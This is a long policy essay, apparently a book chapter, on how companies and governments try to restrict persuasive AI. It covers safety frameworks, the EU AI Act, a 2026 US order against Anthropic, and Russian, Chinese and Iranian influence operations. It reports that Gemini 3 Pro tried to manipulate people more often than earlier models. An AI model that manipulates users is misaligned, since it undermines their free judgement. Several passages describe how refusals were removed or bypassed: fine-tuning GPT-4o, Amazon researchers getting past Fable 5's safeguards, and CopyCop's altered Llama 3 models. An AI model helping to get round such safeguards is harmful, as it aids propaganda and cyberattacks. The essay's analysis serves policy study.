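OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released that April, dropped persuasion and now tracks only three areas. It concentrates on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must be plausible, measurable,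 severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and the safeguards that back it up.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework is partly defensible. The measured effects of AI persuasion are a few points on an opinion scale and mostly fade within months, which is far less serious than thousands of deaths. Critics still objected. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that he had thought persuasion one of the best features of the old framework, partly because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. He also rejected the approach of defending only against dangers that can be described in detail. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that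 OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The experiment with GPT-4o suggests that his concern was justified, since fine-tuning removed nearly all of the model's refusals.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, but left it out of its commitments because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood. It relies instead on its usage policy, which forbids coordinated networks of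 fake accounts whichever model the customer uses to run them.

Unlike a usage policy, a threshold can make a company measure persuasiveness before release, when it can still change the model. This may not have achieved much. OpenAI released the unusually persuasive March 2025 version of GPT-4o while persuasion was still a tracked category. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under its new threshold and reported that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but that Google had too little data to tell whether the increase was real.

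The frameworks also don't measure refusal, which matters more than a threshold to a propagandist with a hosted account. Google had a manipulation threshold and still released the model that argued for almost anything in the 2026 tests, while OpenAI had dropped the category and its model hardly ever complied with the most extreme requests.

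## What governments can restrict by law

A law can bind every developer in a country, while a company's promises about its models bind only that company, which can change them. Some laws regulate the model itself, and others regulate access to it, its uses, or the distribution of the text it writes. What a law regulates largely determines whom the government can reach.

| The law acts on | Example | Within reach | Out of reach |
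|---|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers who want to sell in the EU | Developers who can do without that market, and copies people have already downloaded |
| Access | The American order to Anthropic of June 2026 | Providers of hosted models | Self-hosted models and foreign providers |
| Use | The EU ban on manipulative techniques | Companies, parties and residents whom an authority can identify | Anonymous users and foreign states |
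| Distribution | Labelling and political advertising rules | Social media companies, advertisers and declared campaigns | Fake accounts nobody has found, and services abroad that ignore the rules |

### Rules for the model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2025, developers who release a new one in the EU have had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models above that threshold must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

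The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, and emphasizes long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework about three months before it signed the code and agreed to assess the risk again in Europe. Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta refused and has to show compliance some other way.

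The small model from the British experiments falls well below the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six calculations per weight for each token (word or part of a word) of training text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

calculations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would need a reason to look. Someone who downloads the model and tunes it for persuasion is also unlikely to take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally happens only if the tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and tuning for persuasion needs far less.

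The United States tried to control models as exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for trusted destinations. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control weights the public could freely download. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

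The data-centre security conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also expressly allowed "intentional publication" of weights and did not prohibit remote access to a hosted model. They were mainly meant to prevent theft. For instance, if someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the data centre had to restrict that interface to a narrow, closely reviewed channel.

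Persuasion played almost no part in the rule's justification. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. In its discussion of risks, it mentioned disinformation only when quoting a speech by President Biden.

The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it, so it was still legally in effect even though officials were ignoring it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is therefore not quite right that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office.

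### Control over access in the United States

The American government's next attempt was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based only on their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention persuasion, and it states that its framework does not authorise compulsory licensing.

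Federal testing also depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The closest it has come to testing persuasion was a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. This tests for bias, and a biased model may still be bad at changing people's minds.

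On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing under its own framework, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Its letter to Anthropic covered the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter.

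The government used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

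The order's legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

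These powers would be poorly suited to restricting persuasion even if the courts accepted them. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an export control might cover: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. Outputs count only if they contain information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but an argument about immigration would not. The letter's other legal ground concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It might cover an influence operation run by one of those services, but not one run by an advertising agency or a domestic party.

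### The June order as a test

The order is a rare chance to see what happens when a government suddenly withdraws a leading model. A Chinese laboratory gave away a replacement, but it took longer than the one day people often suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
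| 13 June | The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) offers its new model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dates for GLM-5.2 come from Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), and most of the other dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrawing "the controls in the June 12 letter".

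The episode shows that a government can shut down a hosted model within hours by writing to one company. Such an order can also be crude. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access along with everyone else.

The same government had no comparable power over Z.ai. It had already put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, cutting it off from the best American chips. But Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 models on about 100,000 processors from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that action taken after a model's release may fail, particularly against open models.

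It is less clear whether the order pushed anyone towards Chinese models. Z.ai could hardly have built GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order did not cause its release, though Z.ai was quick to exploit the timing. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Z.ai's statement that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai's shares rose by over 30% in a day, but this reflects investors' enthusiasm and does not measure how many users switched. Gordon also reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were all Chinese in the week of the order. But the order came on the Friday evening, so most of this use must have preceded it.

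GLM-5.2 also scored lower than Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, 1,266 to 1,587, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, scored 1,356, so the best substitute for many of Fable's users was another American hosted model. Few people could run GLM-5.2 at home, since its weights take up 1.5 terabytes.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, the order only kept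 from attackers what they could easily get elsewhere.

The same question would arise if a government ordered a company to withdraw a persuasive model. The answer might be even less favourable, because losing the best hosted model might reduce a propagandist's effect by only a few points. The government would also need to act quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, only 15 days after Fable returned.

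### Europe's ban on manipulative techniques

Laws on use avoid this problem in principle, because they apply whichever model a person chooses. The clearest example is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Its first ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in a way that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of a person's awareness, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
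2. **Objective or effect.** Distorting behaviour is either the aim or the result. An authority does not have to prove that anyone intended harm.
3. **Material distortion.** The system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. A slight nudge is not enough.
4. **A different decision.** People decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
5. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

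A chatbot that tricks cancer patients into giving up treatment for a fake cure would probably meet all five conditions, but most political persuasion would not. The chatbots in the British experiments moved opinions by around ten points, but that does not show that they changed decisions. Even if some people then voted differently, an authority would have to show that the votes caused significant harm, and the harms described in the Act's preamble are mainly to physical health, mental health and finances. The Commission's guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, meaning persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to choose.

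Lies are easier for the law to cover. The guidelines treat both false and misleading information as deceptive, so a chatbot that arranges true facts to suggest a falsehood could meet the first condition, though it would still have to meet the other four. For example, an authority could immediately prove that the fake Bengali news written for the Awami League was deceptive, but would struggle to prove that the deception caused readers to make a harmful decision.

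Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban applies even if the system uses no deceptive technique. It could apply to a chatbot that pressures people in debt to take out ruinous loans. It does not list loneliness, which an AI companion might exploit.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. An authority could investigate LKM, the French agency with the 70 fake news sites, but would have no practical way to fine a seminary in Mashhad. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European government's own psychological operations.

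The United States has tried to punish individual foreign operators. In 2018 it charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, but none has stood trial. Prosecutors dropped the case against the company that had funded the agency, although it had sent lawyers to court. The charges exposed the operation and made travel riskier for those named, but that is a small penalty for people who work for their own government at home.

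The AI Act deals with elections more directly in its list of high-risk systems, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote, except for tools that only help organise a campaign. A party that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a canvasser would become legally responsible for it, and would have to manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to election systems. The ban on manipulative techniques stays in force, as do the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

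### Labels, advertising and China's rules

The EU also regulates how AI output reaches people. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires advertisements to show who paid for them, limits the use of personal data to target voters, and bars sponsors from outside the EU during the three months before an election. Personalisation added little in the British experiments, so the limits on targeting may weaken a persuasive chatbot less than requiring it to name its sponsor.

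China has some of the strictest domestic rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have had to carry a hidden label in the file's data, and a visible one where they might mislead the public. Social media companies must check for the hidden labels, and nobody may maliciously remove them. A public chatbot that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and builds emotional ties with users. The rules would forbid emotional manipulation and require services to remind users that they are talking to a machine and prompt them to take a break after two hours.

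China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not an organisation that uses its own model to write propaganda for readers in Taiwan or Latin America. A state can therefore control persuasion strictly at home while leaving its operators free to practise it abroad.

Laws written for elections often focus on fake recordings. South Korea bans realistic AI-made video, images and sound in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, but the ban does not cover text, which is enough for a chatbot to persuade people. California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer to covering persuasive chatbots. It prohibits hiding that an account is automated in order to deceive someone about the content of its messages and influence their vote, but an operator can avoid liability by disclosing the bot.

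Disclosure probably won't make people much harder to persuade, since the election experiments found an effect even on people who knew that an AI would try to persuade them. A label can still show voters who is responsible for a message, and it gives an authority a rule to enforce.

### The free-speech objection

Free speech advocates object that a law against persuasive AI would punish speech for being effective. Political argument is meant to change minds, and it has stronger legal protection than almost any other speech. A ban would also stop a small party from using a chatbot to explain its policies, while richer parties could still pay for canvassers and advertisements.

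The free speech objection rests on the rights of the people who use a chatbot and listen to it, so the chatbot needs no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda posted from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, because the law interfered with Americans' right to receive the material. Lies have some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and a majority refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. In 2025 a federal judge cited free speech in striking down a California law aimed at AI-made fakes and other deceptive election content.

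Critics also ask who would decide what counts as manipulation. The June order concerned cyberattacks, but it gives them some support. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Defense Secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. A government could use a power to withdraw models for being too persuasive against a company it dislikes at least as easily as a power based on cyber risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quotes, fears that even voluntary security arrangements could spread to "content-related matters".

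The usual reply is that a law can target deception and concealment without restricting the opinion itself. Fraud and impersonation are already illegal in many settings, and courts have accepted disclosure requirements more readily than bans. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the government to classify certain foreign films as "political propaganda" and require a notice about their origin, though the films could still be shown. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the court struck down limits on what companies could spend on election messages but voted eight to one to uphold a requirement to disclose who had paid for them.

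This reply is strong against covert operations like those that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed, which depended on false names and invented institutions. But a law that made every political speaker give a name would probably fail, because in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A requirement to disclose only that the speaker is a machine is less demanding and should be easier to defend. The reply also doesn't cover honest persuasion, however effective it is. A law against deception would not stop a party from openly running a chatbot that moves opinions by ten points with accurate, one-sided arguments.

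## States and organisations that run their own models

Account bans and fines have little effect on an organisation that runs its own model in a country that won't prosecute it. The best-documented example is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that seems to have switched from OpenAI's models to models on its own server during 2024.

### How CopyCop changed models

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the first detailed account of the network's use of AI, describes 12 websites with names like the Boston Times and the Miami Chronicle. The operators took articles from real news organisations, including Fox News and Al Jazeera, and used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. By March 2024 the network had uploaded more than 19,000 articles, and most of the sites seemed to publish automatically every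 hour.

The operators carelessly left their instruction to the model in more than 90 articles on one site. It asked for a conservative stance against the French government's liberal policies. From this and other traces, Recorded Future, a security company, judged that the model was very likely one of OpenAI's. The company linked the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who went to Russia in 2016. Dougan has said that he owned some of them but has denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

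The network barely slowed after the company published its findings on 9 May 2024. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that the operators registered nearly all of 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, and invented more than 1,000 journalists to write for them. They also left fewer traces of AI in the articles. They did stop using the software that counted their visitors, probably after realising that it had helped investigators find the sites.

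By October 2024, the Washington Post had reported that the network was running its own models. In December the American government imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that produced fake stories about candidates in that year's election. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the centre built a server for its AI tools with money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU also helped pay for at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

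Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) reports that the network had added more than 300 websites since January, some of them in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. It concludes that the operators were very likely writing their articles with self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refused requests. These models had 8 billion weights, like the small model in the British experiments, so they needed little hardware.

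Some parts of this account are much firmer than others.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The network published AI-written articles | Instructions and chatbot replies left in the text | Established |
| It first used OpenAI's models | The wording of those leftovers | Very likely, according to Recorded Future |
| It later ran altered Llama 3 models itself | Dougan's own statements, code visible in a television interview, and a login page on a server linked to him | Very likely, according to Recorded Future |
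| The GRU paid for the server | A statement by the U.S. Treasury and newspaper reports | An official accusation, made without published proof |
| Restrictions on hosted models caused the switch | Dougan's complaints about Western models | Inferred |

The reason for the switch matters most for judging displacement, but it is also the least certain part of the account. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever banned the network. According to the U.S. Treasury, the centre built its server to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would have blocked it. Being blocked by a web host is a different obstacle from being refused by a chatbot. Dougan objected to the models' outlook. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. The operators therefore had several reasons to want their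 own server, and restrictions on hosted models were probably only one.

### The price of switching

The self-hosted models made visible mistakes. An article from February 2025 on a fake American news site included the model's statement that it could not visit websites and had no information from after January 2023. An "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Elsewhere, the site published output in which the model called the operator's text confusing and asked for more context. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, so operators who wanted a model that would not refuse may have ended up with a less reliable one.

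But the network had made the same kind of mistake with OpenAI's models, and there is no published comparison of how often it happened before and after the switch. A small model probably makes more errors than a leading hosted one, but in both periods the operators also failed to read what they published. Any loss of quality from switching would probably be smaller today, because small open-weight models have improved a good deal since the 2024 ones the network used.

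A model without refusals can still have the bias Dougan complained about. It will write what its operator asks for, but its training text shapes how it describes the war in Ukraine when the prompt doesn't specify a slant. Dougan had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain the models on. The bias was probably more of a nuisance than a barrier, since the network's early instructions show that even a hosted model would slant an article on request.

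The figure of 300 websites overstates how productive the network was. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. Still, the network clearly kept expanding after it lost access to OpenAI's models or stopped using them.

### A refusal in Japan's election season

In a Chinese case from October 2025, displacement happened much faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The user's draft plan had six parts, including hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a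 progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead.

OpenAI found a rare hashtag from the progress report on several websites, along with matching memes that its own models had not made. CyberScoop thought the group had probably used a different model to prepare the campaign. This is plausible because the user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. However, the finished campaign followed five of the six parts of the user's draft, so the group may not have needed any model to plan it. Either way, the refusal delayed the group by at most two weeks.

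The user's reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. OpenAI could not confirm these numbers or the use of local models. Social media companies hindered the campaign against Takaichi more than ChatGPT did. By the user's count, the companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

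### GoLaxy and the market for contractors

China also has a large industry of private companies that do this work for the state. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, a former government technologist, a link to 399 pages of internal documents from one of them, Beijing-based GoLaxy. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he studied the documents with the political scientist Brett Benson, who was sceptical at first. Goldstein and Benson have since released the archive publicly in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

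The documents describe convincing fake online personas, written by AI, that adapt their messages to individual targets. The documents also include profiles of 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations when the New York Times asked about them, and a section on its government connections disappeared from its website. The company grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

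Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) quotes Benson's conclusion that the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply". The documents support this less strongly than the quotation suggests. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) compared them with procurement records and the websites of GoLaxy's competitors, and found that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing and human operators did much of the work. GoLaxy had struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona had to post from its own device, with a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which made a large network expensive to run.

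The companies in this industry build DeepSeek's models into their products, either directly or as the basis for their own models. It is not clear where GoLaxy's copy runs, but that hardly matters for American restrictions, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and anyone can download its weights. AI has also removed a bottleneck for campaigns abroad. Ohlberg reports that staff with good foreign-language skills are scarce, which held back these campaigns much more than domestic ones.

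Shutting down GoLaxy would probably not change much. In 2016 the Chinese government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to bad publicity, and courts, hospitals and tax offices have been buying monitoring services ever since. Many companies offer nearly the same products, so customers who lost one supplier to sanctions could easily switch to another, much as users of a banned chatbot do.

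### Why Iran may not have needed its own model

Iran has used AI heavily in its propaganda, but there is no public evidence that it has run its own language model to produce it. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) finds that AI sped up methods Iran already used. For example, a group called Explosive Media took about a day to make each of its two-minute Lego-style videos mocking Donald Trump. Its representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer, though it is uncertain who was behind particular videos.

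Another Iranian network, Storm-2035, had used ChatGPT to write in several languages and a commercial image generator to create a face for at least one fake person. Within a day of the American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, its accounts switched from posting about Scottish independence to defending the Iranian government. Sanctions have held back Iran's own AI industry, but Iranian operators can reach foreign services with a VPN, so they have had little reason to accept the unreliability that CopyCop did.

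The lack of evidence could also mean that Iran has been careful. A self-hosted model leaves no records with an AI company. Dougan showed his code on television, the Chinese official pasted secret reports into ChatGPT, and somebody leaked GoLaxy's files. A discreet organisation would have avoided these mistakes, so the number of states and companies running their own models for propaganda is unknown.

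### Which restrictions affect whom

These cases suggest that the same restriction can stop one user and hardly inconvenience another.

| | Wealthy state | Contractor | Lone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models within reach | Its own, or the largest open-weight models | Hosted models, or open-weight models adapted for customers | Hosted models, or a small model on a home computer |
| Restrictions with little effect | Account bans, refusals and foreign laws | Refusals and bans by one AI company | A single account ban, licence terms |
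| Restrictions that can still hurt | Limits on advanced chips, removal of fake accounts | Sanctions, bad publicity, removal of fake accounts | Repeated bans, refusals, domestic law, removal of fake accounts |

A wealthy state can afford to run the largest models, and a limit on chips would do little to stop it from running a small one. A contractor is more vulnerable than a state because it needs paying customers, staff and usually a bank account, so sanctions can make its work harder even when it has all the AI it needs. However, American sanctions would do much less harm to a Chinese company that sells only to Chinese officials than to a French advertising agency.

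Lone operators depend most on hosted models because they have the least time and technical help. Many could still run a small model such as Llama 3 at home, but they would have to deal with its errors themselves. The man in Bangladesh who wrote fake news for the Awami League rotated through 29 Claude accounts instead.

A sponsor can change which category an operator belongs to. Dougan looks like a lone operator with state backing. The GRU's money probably mattered more for the websites and the server that supplied them with content than for the model, which was small and free. A restriction on AI could not have cut off that money, and the sanctions of December 2024 came too late to prevent the operation's growth in 2025.

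### Who gains when persuasive AI spreads

Restrictions that keep persuasive models scarce still leave them with those who already have them, mainly a few AI companies and the governments that can build their own or compel those companies to help. The size of their advantage depends on what makes a model persuasive.

The British experiments suggest that holding back the weights of the largest models would preserve only a modest lead in persuasion. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a state with a thousand times its rival's computing power would gain less than 5 points. The reward model alone raised the small Llama model's effect by 3 points, about as much as an eightyfold increase in compute would. On those figures, many organisations can compete with the richest developers, and limits on compute would do little to prevent it.

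Post-training could still favour the biggest companies. They can keep a successful method secret, as OpenAI has done with whatever made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o so persuasive. They also see a huge number of conversations, while an outsider would have to pay perhaps $170,000 for enough conversations to train one reward model. A company would still need to find out whether its users had changed their minds, but it could ask them cheaply.

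The spread of the technology helps some deserving people. A small party could answer a rich one's campaign, and a dissident could write in languages she doesn't speak. These users are also the most likely to obey a ban. The GRU would ignore it, so a restriction that doesn't reach covert operators can put honest competitors at a disadvantage.

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, predicted that better persuasion tools would lead a smaller number of stronger ideologies, with fewer internal splits, to displace the rest. He saw history partly as a contest between ideologies, each trying to keep its followers and win over others, and he thought better tools would help with both. The balance might not change if every ideology had equally good tools, but he expected access to be uneven. Larger movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, which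 would also get better with use.

Kokotajlo pointed out that even a small advantage can matter if it compounds. Suppose two movements start out the same size, and in each round of recruitment one of them multiplies its membership by a factor 10% higher than the other's. After n rounds it will be 1.1ⁿ times as large:

| Rounds of recruitment | Size relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
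| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times |
| 50 | 117 times |

This works only if the converts stay and recruit others. The opinion changes in the chatbot experiments mostly faded within months, and they concerned single issues rather than whole ideologies. In a field experiment, even two months of covert persuasion achieved little. So there is little evidence so far for the compounding on which the argument depends. The evidence is less informative about the tools a movement might use on its own members, who could talk to a trusted chatbot every day for years.

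Kokotajlo called his own predictions hasty. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and thought defences would improve too. He put only a 5% chance on AI persuasion being a more important problem than making AI itself safe.

### Will rival persuaders cancel out?

A more hopeful view is that persuaders on opposite sides will neutralise each other. If two parties send equally good chatbots to the same voter, she hears the best case for each and may end up with roughly the same views, but better informed. True claims might even have an advantage. When Costello and colleagues limited GPT-4o to accurate arguments, it remained good at debunking conspiracy theories but lost most of its ability to promote them. Kokotajlo considered whether truth would win if everyone had good tools, but thought it unlikely because decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect.

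In the main British and election studies, each participant talked with an AI model that argued for one side, so the results don't show what happens when the other side replies. In the conspiracy experiment, truth's advantage depended on an accuracy rule that propagandists won't impose on themselves.

Giving both sides the same model removes one source of inequality but leaves others, such as differences in reach. Suppose two parties use a model that moves each listener 10 points towards whichever party is using it. If one party reaches 30% of voters and the other reaches 10%, average opinion shifts 3 points towards the first and 1 point towards the second, a net gain of 2 points for the first.

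Censorship can prevent people from hearing the opposing case. The Chinese government can delete criticism on domestic platforms while its contractors post on foreign ones. Ohlberg notes that the government generally cannot censor abroad, but that fake accounts can have a similar effect by flooding a discussion or reporting a critic's posts in bulk. The Chinese official who used ChatGPT described both tactics. His reports claimed that operators had provoked one dissident into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also described fake Bluesky accounts set up in the names of leading dissidents, in case the real people tried to move there. A better chatbot would not have helped the dissidents much, because their problem was getting heard.

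Two opposing persuaders can do damage even if their effects cancel out. People who expect every argument to come from a manipulative machine may stop listening to arguments and trust only those who seem to belong to their own group. Kokotajlo suspected that many people already behaved this way. Something similar happened in Iran in 2026, where AI-made pictures exaggerated the crowds at pro-government rallies. Recorded Future reports that people then dismissed real photographs of such rallies as fakes, including some by a New York Times photographer. If people distrust real evidence, honest witnesses would lose one of their few advantages over liars, even if average opinion did not change.

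### Do democracies need persuasive AI for defence?

Some of these problems suggest that democracies should build persuasive AI themselves. They cannot silence foreign propaganda as China can, so they have to answer it. Kokotajlo thought powerful persuasion tools might put democracies at a major disadvantage against autocracies, partly because the same advances would make it easier to sow division. A government that has never studied a persuasive model may also underestimate what an opponent's model can do. There is some evidence that such a defence would work, since conversations with AI models have reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

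The main objection is that a government could turn the tool on its own citizens. A ministry able to change voters' minds would be tempted to do so before an election, when voters are supposed to judge the government. Secret campaigns abroad are also risky, because people who discovered one would have good reason to distrust everything else the government told them. The work would also help spread the technology. Ohlberg warns Western universities that joint research with the Chinese Academy of Sciences could serve influence operations, and methods can spread just as easily from a democratic government's laboratory.

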